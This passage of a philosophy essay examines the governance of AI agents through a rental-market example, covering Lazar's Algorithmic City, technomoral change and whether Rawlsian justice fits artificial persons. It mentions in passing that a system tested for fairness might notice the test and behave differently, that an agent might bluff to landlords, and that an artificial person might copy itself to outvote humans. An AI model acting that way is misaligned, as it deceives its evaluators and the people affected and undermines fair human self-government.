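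Lazar calls publicity and the chance to resist "accidental virtues" of law, because governments that rule by law provide them without trying to. Most people have to follow a law voluntarily for it to work, so the government has to publish it, and anyone who can read a law can also criticise or break it. He compares these virtues to the fairness of insurance. As long as insurers can't predict who will fall ill, healthy customers subsidise sick ones, although nobody planned it. Once genetic tests reveal who is at risk, the subsidy disappears unless someone deliberately restores it, at a cost.

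Software can remove the practical need to publicise a rule. A city that wanted to keep families with children out of certain buildings would have to announce the rule, and tenants could protest or sue. A platform could train its agents never to suggest those buildings to families, and the policy would work just as well if nobody knew about it. Software can also make punishment more certain, because a company that controls the whole environment can monitor everyone in it and penalise violations automatically. A few skilled people may evade the controls, but this doesn't help the many who need to use the same platform as everyone else.

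Agents built on language models raise a further difficulty, because much of what they do depends on broad standards that the model interprets case by case. We let human officials interpret standards too, but we choose people we have reason to trust, and can hold them to account if they abuse their discretion. Lazar thinks neither safeguard works for a model. A company can make the process more transparent by publishing the principles it trains a model on, but readers still can't tell how the model will weigh one principle against another when a landlord and a tenant disagree.

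### Can an intermediary be neutral?

Liberal governments aim to justify their rules without taking sides between different ideas of a good life. They can't ensure that every way of life does equally well, but they can set outer limits on conduct and otherwise stay silent. Lazar gives three reasons why the people who run intermediaries will find it harder to stay neutral.

Neutrality is harder for those who control agents than for a legislature, partly because they have far more to decide. A legislature can leave the order in which people view flats to chance and habit, but an agent has to put some flat at the top of its list, and a preference for short commutes or quiet streets suits some people better than others. Those who control agents also lack a middle ground between forbidding and endorsing. In a physical city people can do most things unless a law stops them, whereas on a platform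 they can do only what the designers have enabled, which in Lazar's view makes the designers partly responsible for what users do. Lazar also argues that hands-off government online usually turns toxic, so neutrality loses one of its main attractions.

The reason about endorsement is the weakest of these, and Lazar notes that it depends on a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which consequentialists reject. The first reason is more persuasive, though it may apply less to agents than to older platforms. A search page ranks flats in roughly the same way for everybody, while an agent can ask the tenant whether she cares more about quiet or her commute. But the agent's designers must still choose what it asks and what it assumes when she doesn't answer.

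In the second of his Stanford lectures, Lazar found a related gap in theories of free speech. According to MINT Lab's *Tanner Lectures*, a summary from his own research group, he argued that philosophers have concentrated on which limits to place on speech. That gives little help to anyone who has to decide whose speech other people will see, so he wants a theory of "communicative justice" to guide such decisions. An agent that summarises a tenant's messages and decides which landlord's offer to mention first makes the same sort of choice on a small scale.

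### Agents run by platforms and agents run by their users

Lazar expects that agents could become "universal intermediaries" between a person and all of their digital technology. Someone with such an agent would tell it what they wanted instead of opening a listing site, an email program and a banking app. They would mostly read its summaries of what other people had written to them.

It matters a great deal who controls an agent like that. If the listing platform runs the tenant's agent, the platform decides which flats the agent knows about, how hard it bargains and whether it tells the landlord that the tenant has to move by the end of the month. The platform may also run the landlord's agent. It would then have power over both tenant and landlord and set the balance of power between them, and it could change either for every customer overnight.

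Lazar prefers agents that answer to their users. Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists *Build Agent Advocates, not Platform Agents*, a 2025 paper with Noam Kolt and Sayash Kapoor, the co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*. A tenant who runs her own agent, and has the right to send it onto platforms, takes back much of the power the platform would have had over her. The company that trained the model would still have some power over her, because its training determines what the agent will refuse to do.

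But her gain does little to address the other two kinds of power. Having a loyal agent gives her an advantage over applicants who don't have one. If thousands of tenants run loyal agents, the rental market changes for everyone in ways no individual user chose. Some rules would still be needed on how agents may treat other people, such as whether they may bluff or apply for fifty flats at once, and someone would need the authority to make those rules. So user control mostly addresses worries about power over users, and leaves open who should govern relations between users.

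Lazar argues that a tenant's ability to switch to another company's agent does not justify a platform's power over her, as the platform's defenders may claim. If most landlords use one platform, it affects her whether or not she signs up. A choice between two badly run platforms gives neither of them a right to govern her, and telling her to take it or leave it does not treat her as an equal. Lazar also argues that if the existence of a well-run competitor were enough to justify a bad platform, the bad one would benefit from good government that it had not provided.

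Lazar supports regulation but, unlike some, doesn't think the problem can be left to regulators. He distinguishes the government of algorithms from government by algorithms. A regulated platform still makes thousands of decisions about its users, and he doubts that a state can simply hand its authority to a company, especially when many of the users live outside that state. He compares this to Elizabeth Anderson's argument that an employer's power over its staff isn't acceptable just because employment law permits it.

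He admits that these companies have less power than a state, which can imprison people or send them to war. Losing a Google account is much less serious. He would hold intermediaries to a higher standard as they come to govern more of people's lives and as fewer executives control them. By that measure, today's letting agents need modest safeguards, while a universal intermediary would need safeguards much closer to those we demand of a government.

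### The republican reply

Republicans can say they already have the theory Lazar is looking for. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that the republican idea of freedom identifies what is wrong with algorithms for advertising and social media, and should guide how societies adopt AI. He uses Pettit's definition, on which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in some of the other's choices at will and with impunity. In Hamilton's example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that targeted adverts will give away the surprise. He changes his behaviour because somebody could interfere with him, even though nobody has. A tenant might likewise hide a pregnancy from her own AI agent in case the platform told landlords.

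A republican can easily object to Pre-Emptopolis, because its designers can remove anyone's options whenever they like and nobody can call them to account. This objection applies whether or not the inhabitants are able to disobey. Lazar's thought experiment therefore exposes a gap in theories of the duty to obey, but other parts of political philosophy may have no such gap.

Lazar declines the republican ideal for two reasons. He thinks we neither can nor should eliminate the possibility of interference, so he prefers to reduce the risk of it. He also thinks "non-domination" combines several concerns (liberty, relational equality and collective self-determination) that explain more when kept separate.

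The first reason is partly unfair to Pettit, whose definition condemns only power that someone can use with impunity. A platform that its users could effectively hold to account would still have power over them without dominating them. But accountability always comes in degrees, and a large enough group of people could always combine against one person, so republicans also have to say how much risk is tolerable. The second reason seems stronger to me. If the Oversight Board really could overrule Facebook and users could challenge its decisions, some republicans might be satisfied, while Lazar would still ask who had authorised it. That disagreement can go unnoticed if we ask only about "domination" rather than asking his questions separately.

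The two views also differ on who, or what, can dominate. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, since an algorithm has no will and leaves less to officials' moods and prejudices. Sparks and Jayaram add that this works only if the algorithm doesn't just transmit its makers' will. By their reasoning, a Pre-Emptopolis run by software whose designers died long ago might contain no domination. Lazar says that we must still ask whether the system has a right to govern. This difference will matter more if agents come to make more decisions that no person foresees or controls.

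### Is the power new?

The philosopher Renée Jørgensen agrees with Lazar that theories about state coercion fit the Algorithmic City badly, but she thinks he looked for help in the wrong place. In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, Jørgensen (2023) points out that he begins with the people who hold power and asks what entitles them to it. One can also begin with the people subject to power and ask what options they need to avoid oppression. Feminist philosophers such as Susan Okin and Iris Marion Young did this decades ago for families, workplaces and markets. They had to, because much of what held women back was neither a command nor the work of any one ruler.

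Jørgensen also denies that law differs from software as much as Lazar suggests. She distinguishes options that exist only because a society recognises them, such as being married or standing for office, from general-purpose ones like speaking or selling. Those who control the rules can make options of the first kind impossible for some people simply by not recognising them as eligible. Well into the 1880s, many married women in America could not hold property in their own names because the law treated a wife as part of her husband's legal person, which left them no ban to break. General-purpose options are hard to control anywhere. When the Chinese authorities suppressed criticism in 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper in the street, and people online got past the filters by posting the word "good" repeatedly.

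She makes a similar point about neutrality, which is that no government sets fair starting conditions and then stops intervening. A city, for example, has to choose a shape for its benches, and armrests in the middle keep homeless people from lying down. Lawmakers also have to decide who counts as a parent.

Jørgensen accepts that automated rules depend less on the cooperation of junior officials, who have often softened bad laws by not enforcing them, and that people may tolerate censorship more easily when it takes the form of a refused service. Still, I think her criticism seriously weakens the claim that our theories are inadequate. Lazar shows that one influential tradition has neglected this kind of power, but Jørgensen shows that another has studied it closely. We still have to apply that work to agents, which is much easier than inventing a theory. Jørgensen's own proposal borrows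 the philosopher Quill Kukla's idea of a "right to the city", which holds that people should be able to change the places they live in as well as use them. For the flat-hunters, that would mean a say in the rules the agents follow.

Lazar has written a reply, which will appear in his book *The Algorithmic City* (previously titled *Connected by Code*). According to its announcement, the book will contain both Stanford lectures, commentaries by Jørgensen, Narayanan, the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the philosopher Joshua Cohen, and his response to all four. His 2026 CV lists the final manuscript as submitted to Oxford University Press, but the book doesn't seem to have come out yet.

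### Whose values?

Lazar often writes of what "we" value and of a community that governs itself. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist who heard an early version of the argument, points out in *Algorithms and the justification of power* that collective self-determination can conflict with individual freedom. He worries about ordinary people using digital platforms to enforce conformity on one another. For example, tenants might vote by a large majority for agents that check every applicant's social media. The process would be democratic, but an applicant with unpopular opinions would still lose the flat. Lazar wants to protect both values, but he gives no general rule for choosing between them. MacInnes adds that Lazar concentrated on private companies, although outside the West the state often runs or directs such systems.

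A critic on the left could go further and say that talk of shared civic values hides a conflict over money. Landlords want higher rents than tenants want to pay, and companies buy agents partly to save on wages. A fairer procedure for writing the agents' rules wouldn't give these groups the same interests, and the side with more money would probably have more influence over the procedure.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal theorist Scott Veitch supplies part of this case, though he is criticising faith in regulation rather than Lazar. He argues that market competition drives the development of AI, and that investors are in effect betting on a fall in the value of human labour. He also makes the much stronger claim that autonomous systems are starting to escape the law altogether, because they are not legal persons and don't respond to sanctions. That doesn't follow, because the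 firms that build and deploy an agent can be punished even though the agent can't.

The economic criticism is harder to answer. Lazar says that the fortunes of some leading figures in technology have no place in a just society, and his concern with power between users covers landlords and tenants. But his ideal of relational equality is about how people relate to one another, which he contrasts with equality in the distribution of goods. It implies that a landlord's agent shouldn't be able to bully a tenant, but not how much of the money saved by automation the tenant should get. We still need a theory like Rawls's to decide that, so Lazar's three questions can add to the older theories of distribution but can't replace them.

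### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the question of who may set limits on a model reached the American courts. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

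Two courts then reached different results under different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

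Lazar's questions help separate the issues here. Whether governments should use AI for mass surveillance is a question about ends, and someone can agree with Anthropic about it without thinking that a company should make the final decision. The California ruling was largely about a question of procedure, whether officials may punish a supplier for what it says. Lazar also describes how whoever makes a model keeps some power over everyone who relies on it, and the appeals court's majority was worried about that power when the user was the Pentagon.

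His theory gives reasons on both sides of the question of who should decide. The government has the advantage that voters elected it, unlike Anthropic. But he also holds that authority has to come from the people subject to the power. Americans can at least vote on who surveils them, whereas the people an autonomous weapon would target are mostly foreigners who never authorised the Pentagon to do anything. He also values resistance, which matters here because a government that wants to watch millions of people has until now needed thousands of officials, some of whom might refuse. Software that carries out every lawful order removes that check, and a supplier's refusal partly restores it.

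That makes a reasonable case for letting a company decline such work, but a much weaker one for letting it decide what the military may do. If Anthropic could enforce its limits by changing a model that the armed forces already depended on, a private firm would be governing a public institution without anyone's authorisation. Lazar's theory gives grounds for objecting to both sides, and its obvious remedy is for Congress to set the limits by law. The theory doesn't settle who should prevail in the meantime.

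## The view that technology changes the moral standards used to judge it

Some philosophers of technology, many of them Dutch, think that technologies change moral standards by changing what people notice, what they can choose and what they expect of one another. If AI agents alter what people mean by a promise or a friend, people may end up judging agents by standards that agents helped to produce. In contrast, people who think we lack facts and people who think we lack a theory of who may govern can both treat moral standards as fixed.

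### Neither a neutral tool nor an independent power

The American philosopher Don Ihde described four ways people relate to the world through technology, which *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) summarises. People can use a technology almost as part of their body, like a pair of glasses, or read it, like a thermometer. They can also deal with it as if it were somebody else, or leave it running in the background, like central heating. A tenant can relate to her AI agent in three of these ways in one day, by reading its summary of the new flats, chatting with it about them, and leaving it to search overnight.

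The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek applied Ihde's work to ethics. He holds that technologies mediate, meaning that they help to shape both how the world appears to people and what kind of people they become in dealing with it. He rejects the idea that technology is a neutral instrument, good or bad only in how people use it. He also rejects the opposite view, that it is a separate power that ethics must keep away from human life.

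Verbeek's main example is ultrasound in pregnancy. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) notes that a fetus at 11 weeks is about 8.5 cm long and weighs 30 grams, but can look as big as a newborn on the screen. The fetus also seems to float in empty space, because the picture leaves out the mother's body. Parents therefore see a separate little person, and they may learn its sex from a later scan, so that they can start using its name.

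The scan also turns the fetus into a possible patient. In the Netherlands at the time, doctors offered one scan at 10 to 12 weeks, which measured the thickness of the fetus's neck to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome, and another at 20 weeks to look for defects. Abortion was legal, under certain conditions, until week 24. Parents who had been expecting a child now had to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. They could refuse the scan, but refusing was also a decision, and other people might call it irresponsible.

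The neck measurement gives only a probability. To be certain, the woman needed amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, which by Verbeek's figures caused a miscarriage in about 1 case in 250. Suppose a scan puts the chance of Down's syndrome at 1 in 1,000. If 1,000 women with that result had the test, it would find about one child with the condition and cause about four miscarriages. Doctors offered the scan to every pregnant couple, so any of them might have to ask whether certainty was worth the risk of a miscarriage.

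Verbeek's account of how scans could change decisions is stronger than his evidence that they do. He thinks scans can make abortion less likely, because seeing the fetus strengthens the parents' attachment, or more likely, because they may reveal a defect. For the second effect he cites a 2006 report in the newspaper *Trouw*, which suggested that the 20-week scan had led to more abortions for minor defects such as a harelip. In *A routine tool with far-reaching influence*, a study of Australian midwives, some wondered whether scans make society less tolerant of disability. Some lawmakers have required women to see an image of the fetus before an abortion. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines the assumption behind such laws, that seeing the image changes what a woman does. The laws themselves show only that politicians believe it does.

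Still, the case shows that a technology can change the moral question people face without anyone planning it. Ethicists who asked only whether sound waves harm the fetus would have missed this. Verbeek says the older theories of virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and utilitarianism can all still help parents decide. For instance, a couple may refuse the scan because they believe nobody may end an unborn life, or accept it because a serious disease in the child would affect their other children.

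In his 2011 book *Moralizing Technology*, Verbeek went further and argued that moral agency belongs to combinations of people and things. He wrote that when one person shoots another, we should attribute the agency to the shooter and the gun together. *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* (Selinger 2012) introduces a symposium on the book. One contributor, Martin Peterson, objected that the Matterhorn would also meet Verbeek's conditions, since it shapes the experience of anyone who climbs it. Another, Ibo van de Poel, pointed out that parts need not share the properties of a whole, just as his leg can't think even though he can. He added that laws shape conduct and matter morally without being moral agents. Verbeek replied that he had never claimed that things are moral agents on their own. He also said that human intentions can't fully explain ultrasound's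 effect on abortion practice, because nobody developed it for that purpose.

Van de Poel's comparison with laws lets us accept what the ultrasound case shows without a new theory of agency. The comparison fits AI agents less well because, unlike laws, they choose their next step. But a technology can change people's standards whether or not it is a moral agent.

### How moral beliefs change

Tsjalling Swierstra and other philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for the way technology and morality influence each other. Danaher and Sætra list six ways technology influences morality. The examples in the table apply their list to the rental market.

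| Mechanism | Possible example with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Adding options | A tenant can apply for fifty flats in an evening |
| Changing the cost of decisions | A landlord can reject applicants without having to write to them |
| Enabling new relationships | A lonely tenant confides in her agent |
| Changing burdens and expectations | Landlords come to expect an answer within minutes |
| Changing the balance of power | Applicants with agents get in ahead of those without |
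| Changing perception | A tenant sees homes as a list of scores |

Expectations can change without anyone arguing for the change. Danaher and Sætra give the example of the telephone. When phones were attached to the wall, people who were out had a perfect excuse for not answering. Now that phones are mobile, people who prefer not to be reachable have to explain themselves. Similarly, once an AI agent can answer every message politely, a landlord who doesn't reply to an applicant may seem rude rather than busy.

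Danaher and Sætra say they mean changes in what people believe and do, and they take no position on whether what is actually good or right also changes. This matters for one of Verbeek's favourite examples, which he takes from Gerard de Vries. When doctors first used anaesthesia, critics condemned it on moral and religious grounds; today it would be grossly immoral to operate without it. But a utilitarian in the 1840s already had a good reason to approve of anaesthesia, because it prevents terrible pain. So the example fits equally well with a deeper standard that stayed the same while people got better at applying it.

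### The ventilator and the definition of death

A technology can make a term in an existing standard unclear, so that applying the standard is not enough. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster and colleagues, 2023) defines conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept that may lead people to revise it. Hopster and colleagues belong to a Dutch research programme on socially disruptive technologies. In their *Introduction* to the programme's book, van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues describe these technologies as ones that challenge institutions, practices, beliefs and concepts.

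The standard example is the mechanical ventilator, which pumps air into the lungs of patients who can't breathe on their own. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, explain that by the 1960s it could keep some patients breathing indefinitely after severe brain injuries had left them with no significant brain activity. Until then, breathing, heartbeat and brain function had stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody needed to decide which of them determined whether a patient was dead. Now doctors and families couldn't say whether these patients were dead, so they didn't know whether switching off the ventilator would kill the patient or whether surgeons could take the organs for transplants.

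A doctor could know everything about a patient's heart, lungs and brain and still not know which rules applied. The concept of brain death and new codes of practice gave doctors and families an answer. According to Danaher and Sætra, most ethicists also came to accept keeping a body functioning so that its organs could be donated, preferably with the patient's prior consent.

Hopster and Löhr describe this as adaptation rather than improvement. The new concept of death was better than the earlier confusion, but the old concept had worked well before ventilators existed. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel add that such technologies are disruptive because they leave people uncertain what is right. They find the same pattern with the early pregnancy test and the contraceptive pill. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that the new concepts then shape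 a technology's moral effects. In this case, surgeons could use a patient's organs because the patient counted as dead under the agreed legal and medical definition.

The ventilator is the best historical support for the view that changing technology can make present standards inadequate. A rule against taking vital organs from the living assumes that we can tell who is living, and the ventilator undermined that assumption. But the people who revised the rule changed one part of their moral outlook by relying on values they already held, including consent and concern for patients who needed organs.

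### Concepts that AI agents may disturb

Hopster and Löhr distinguish three kinds of disruption. In a gap, no existing concept fits a new case, as with the patients on ventilators. In an overlap, more than one concept fits. In a misalignment, people apply a concept easily but with results they would reject if they thought about them.

They suggest that "agency" is an example of misalignment. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter warning of "ever more powerful digital minds". Critics replied that such language attributes agency to software and so distracts from the accountability of the companies that build it. The dispute has continued now that companies sell products called agents. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a May 2026 symposium, describes a tension between how computer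 scientists use the word and other ideas of agency.

Promising may be a case of overlap. The leasing office's email in North Carolina accepted a later date for the rent, which looks like a promise. But if the landlord's AI agent sent it by mistake, no person had decided to accept that date, so the email looks more like a faulty printout. One could settle the matter by considering the purpose of promises, which is to let people rely on one another. The tenant can't plan her month if the office may disown anything its software writes. That is a reason to hold people to what their AI agents promise, except in cases of obvious error, much as we often hold employers to what their staff promise. This solution hardly changes the concept of a promise.

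An author usually chooses the words, has the thoughts and answers for the result. A tenant whose AI agent writes her letter to a landlord may do only the last of these. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* criticises the use of AI as a substitute for one's own presence in activities such as writing, which cultivate attention and understanding. Landlords can also no longer learn much about the sender from a thoughtful letter. But politicians have long used speechwriters, and we still hold them to their speeches. *What is conceptual disruption* grades disruptions from mild to severe, and this disruption to the concept of authorship looks mild.

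In *Artificially Generated Friendships?*, Peytchinska argues that we should stop thinking of AI systems as deficient humans or superior tools. She draws on Jacques Derrida's idea that friendship rests on difference rather than sameness, so an AI system wouldn't need a human kind of consciousness to take part in it. Hopster and Löhr describe a similar dispute about love between people and robots. If love depends on how someone speaks and behaves, a good enough robot could love its owner, but if it requires real feelings and intentions, today's robots cannot. They point out that robot makers would profit if people accepted the behavioural definition. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that people are drawn to this definition because generative AI systems invite users to experience their output as coming from someone with intentions or understanding.

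AI agents may also make it less clear what counts as doing something oneself. If the tenant's agent bluffs about a cheaper flat, she may truthfully say that she never lied to the landlord. Accepting that excuse would let anyone who could afford an agent avoid the ordinary duty of honesty. It would be better to count an act as hers when she asked for it or knew it was likely, as we already do when someone sends a friend to lie for them. Cases where she could not have foreseen the bluff are harder to judge.

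*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) distinguishes the morally relevant consequences of using AI agents in medicine from changes to medicine's moral beliefs and practices. When one agent's output becomes another's input, for example, errors can multiply and it becomes harder to say who is liable. Many such consequences resemble problems already discussed in relation to medical AI. But agents can also change moral beliefs and practices, such as what patients and doctors expect of each other.

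Unlike ultrasound machines, AI agents could influence moral standards by taking part in moral discussions. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) treats agents as participants in students' moral discussions. It suggests that a supportive agent may encourage a group to agree, while one that questions assumptions may prolong disagreement. If many people discuss right and wrong with agents, the companies that choose how the agents talk could influence the standards people later use to judge those companies.

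### From changing standards to inadequate ones

Technologies have altered moral standards before. According to the argument from change, AI agents will probably alter them too, so future people will judge agents differently than we do, and our present standards are therefore inadequate.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a change in moral opinion may be for the worse. Suppose agents bluff so often that by 2040 nobody minds a market full of false claims about cheaper flats. That wouldn't show that we were wrong to object. To decide whether the change in opinion was an improvement, we need a standard. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) makes the general point that anyone who asks whether there has been moral progress must first say what would count as progress, and then find out whether it has happened.

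The argument fails even if relativism is true. If right and wrong are whatever a society accepts, then our current standards are the right ones for judging today's agents, even if different standards will be correct in 2040.

A better version of the argument is the "Inductive Worry" in the philosopher Evan Williams's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). Most cultures have turned out to have serious moral blind spots, and we are in much the same position as they were, so we probably have some too. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's argument doesn't assume that future people will be right. It is a good reason for humility, but it applies to our views on prisons and farming as much as to our views on AI agents, and it doesn't identify our mistakes. It also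 depends on our being able to recognise slavery as wrong, so it can't show that all our standards are unreliable.

Danaher and Hopster (2022), in *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, list eight responses to the prospect of radical moral change, without defending any of them. They stress that the right response depends partly on how certain we are about the change. If we had good reason to expect a particular change and to think it an improvement, we could adopt it early. If we know only that something will change, we can do little more than avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. In an article on forecasting values, Hopster argues that forecasters should consider only realistic possibilities and use history as a guide.

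Critics of present standards therefore have to make their case one concept at a time, as happened with death. They have to show that a standard relies on an assumption that AI agents have made false or unclear, and that people can't easily repair the standard. Promising and authorship don't seem to meet that test yet. Friendship might, though people disagreed about what it requires long before chatbots existed.

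### Accompanying technology

Verbeek would object to a demand that we judge the change by a standard technology has not influenced. *Technology design as experimental ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) argues that no such standard exists, because technology has already shaped the ideas people use to criticise it. He compares being against technology to being against gravity or language. He concludes that ethicists should accompany a technology by working with the people who design and use it, rather than act as border guards who admit some technologies and turn others away. They would try to foresee how it will mediate people's perceptions and actions, assess whether those effects are good, and help to design better ones.

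Verbeek anticipates the worry that "anything goes" if ethics has no position outside technology from which to judge it. He answers with Michel Foucault's idea of criticism as testing the limits of one's situation from within. We can still ask where a technology's influence comes from, what it does and whether it could be different, and Verbeek says we can still reject the technology.

On this view, criticism doesn't need a neutral starting point. Letters and telephones may have shaped a tenant's idea of honesty, but she can still use that idea to object to an agent that lies for her. Criticism does still need standards. Verbeek wants ethicists to help shape "good hybrids" of people and technology, and someone has to judge which ones are good. His paper on ultrasound relies partly on the old moral theories to do this. Accompaniment is therefore a way of applying and revising standards while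 a technology develops, when its design is easier to change but its effects are harder to foresee.

An ethicist who spends years working with a company may also come to share its assumptions, a risk that an ethicist who judges the technology from outside avoids, and the company has an interest in which standards survive. One safeguard would be to record how people judge a practice before agents become common and compare this with what they think later. Many patients in 1840 would have welcomed painless surgery, so anaesthesia looks good by the standards people held before it was introduced as well as by ours. When a practice looks good only by the later standards, we should ask what changed people's minds. The same question arises when an AI companion has changed what one person wants. If people in 2040 readily call their AI companions friends, it will matter whether they learned something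 about friendship from living with them or picked up the word from fifteen years of company advertising.

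## The view that theories built for human beings will not fit a society with artificial persons

Everyone with a claim to justice is now a human being, but some philosophers think an AI system could become a person in the moral sense, with rights and duties of its own. Existing theories of justice were built for human beings. Humans have one body each, they die, they need one another, and none is strong enough to dominate all the rest. On this view, theories that work well enough for judging agents that find flats would fail in a society that included artificial persons.

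### The circumstances of justice

The argument starts from Hume's account of when questions of justice arise. In *Of Justice*, a chapter of his 1751 book on morals, he imagined changing the conditions of human life one at a time. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would have a reason to divide goods into mine and yours. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would have no use for promises or fences. He also held that survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever keeps them alive, whoever owned it. Hume concluded that rules of justice bind people because they are useful when resources and generosity are limited.

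Hume also made justice depend on power. If we lived among rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, he thought we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* points out that this is a large difference, since we can demand justice but only beg for charity.

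Rawls called such conditions the circumstances of justice. In his version, many people share a territory and are "roughly similar in physical and mental powers", so that none can dominate the rest. Each person is open to attack, and others can block anyone's plans by joining forces. Resources are moderately scarce. Under these conditions, even self-interested people have reason to accept fair terms of cooperation.

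In his April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends judging technologies in advance, Lazar argued that advanced AI could remove several conditions that existing theories take for granted. These theories, and many of the arguments for them, assume that people are roughly equal, vulnerable to one another and dependent on one another. AI agents that were persons would have very different abilities and weaknesses from humans. They could also split, merge and multiply, which threatens the assumption that each person remains one person. Hume and Rawls hardly needed to state that assumption. Lazar wanted to identify which assumptions would fail, so that philosophers would know what to replace, rather than to predict what such a society would be like.

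### The two moral powers

Fifteen months later, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) set out in detail in *Artificial Persons* how an AI system could be a person. They start from Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, which asks how citizens who will never agree about religion or morality can share fair institutions. Rawls needed an idea of the person that didn't rest on any disputed doctrine about minds or souls. He held that citizens are free and equal because they have two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. Someone who lacked it couldn't be trusted to keep to those terms. The second is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good, without which someone would have nothing to gain from cooperating.

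Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding a principle and applying it to a case are intellectual tasks. Acting *from* justice, rather than obeying its rules only while that is advantageous, is the harder requirement because it seems to need an inner motive. Rawls's concern, they answer, was that citizens who comply only because they are weak will stop once they become strong. A system that reliably kept to fair terms in both positions would address that concern whether or not it felt anything. Researchers could test for this reliability by placing a system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, though a clever system might notice the test and behave differently.

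For the second power, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe an artist who lives for her work and doesn't care whether it makes her happy. Rawls would count this as a conception of the good, so a system without feelings could have one too. It might devote itself to scientific research, and money and freedom would help it do so. One objection is that nothing can go well or badly for a system that feels nothing, any more than for a spreadsheet. They reply that Rawls based citizens' claims on their ability to set their own aims, and gave no weight to how intensely they want things. Training shapes an AI system's aims much as upbringing shapes ours, and in both cases what matters is being able to revise them.

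They say that no present system qualifies. Language models discuss moral questions well but are "deeply inconstant" in acting on the answers, and the idea of one pursuing a conception of the good over something like a human lifetime is "presently fanciful". They think developers would probably have to build in the two powers deliberately, along with lasting memory and stable commitments. This gives people a chance to decide whether to create artificial persons at all.

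### Four ways to respond

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe four possible responses to their argument.

1. *Revise* Rawls's conception of the person by adding a requirement of sentience.
2. *Reject* it in favour of one that rests on a fuller, more controversial theory of what persons are.
3. *Extend* to artificial persons the same rights and duties that human beings have.
4. *Rethink* what persons owe one another when some are human and some are not.

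They think all four may be defensible, but they argue at length against revising. Sentience is the sort of disputed subject that Rawls wanted to keep out of politics. Suppose non-sentient systems had kept to fair terms for years, helped to produce a surplus and asked for a share. People who refused because the systems lacked "real" understanding would have to explain what feelings would have added to the work or the cooperation. Making rights depend on the degree of sentience would be worse, because it would create a caste system in which people with blunted emotions ranked below others. It would also require the state to examine citizens' inner lives, which Rawls wanted to avoid by measuring fair shares in things like rights, opportunities and money.

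Lazar briefly defended rejection in 2023. He and Howells-Whitaker now oppose it because it means imposing a disputed theory on fellow citizens who can reasonably disagree with it, at a time when disagreement about AI is likely to grow.

In their view, Rawls's theory cannot be extended to artificial persons because he designed his principles for one kind of creature. Artificial persons could restore themselves from back-ups and live indefinitely. They would need electricity and computer chips instead of food and shelter, and they might not need human cooperation at all. It would also be harder to choose principles as Rawls asked, without knowing one's own place in society. A human being may be unable to imagine the position of a person with no inner life, although an artificial person trained on human writing might be able to imagine a human being's position.

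So they tentatively choose to rethink. They leave open whether the two kinds of person would share a constitution or live under separate ones, like neighbouring peoples. Their call for "a new political philosophy" is more modest than it sounds. They rely on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that any principle that depends on facts rests on a deeper one that doesn't. If he is right, our basic convictions about fairness, equality and freedom could survive, and philosophers would have to work out what those convictions imply for a mixed society.

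### One person, one vote

Suppose a town with 1,000 human voters admits one artificial person as a citizen. The night before an election, it makes 1,000 copies of itself, each with the same memories and values and both moral powers. If every copy gets a vote, the original and its copies have 1,001 votes and can outvote all the human voters. Fewer copies would usually be enough. If the human voters split 520 to 480, the original and 40 copies could reverse the result, by 521 to 520.

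The town might instead give the whole group one vote. That seems right on election day, when the copies are nearly identical and could merge again the next morning. But if they stay separate for ten years, do different jobs and come to disagree about taxes, 1,001 persons would be sharing one vote, each with about a thousandth of a human voter's say. If having the two moral powers makes someone an equal citizen, this is a serious injustice.

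One compromise is to count copies as separate voters once they differ enough. Officials would then have to examine what each copy remembers and believes, which is close to the inspection of inner lives that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want the state to avoid. A waiting period, like the one children go through before they can vote, would only postpone the problem.

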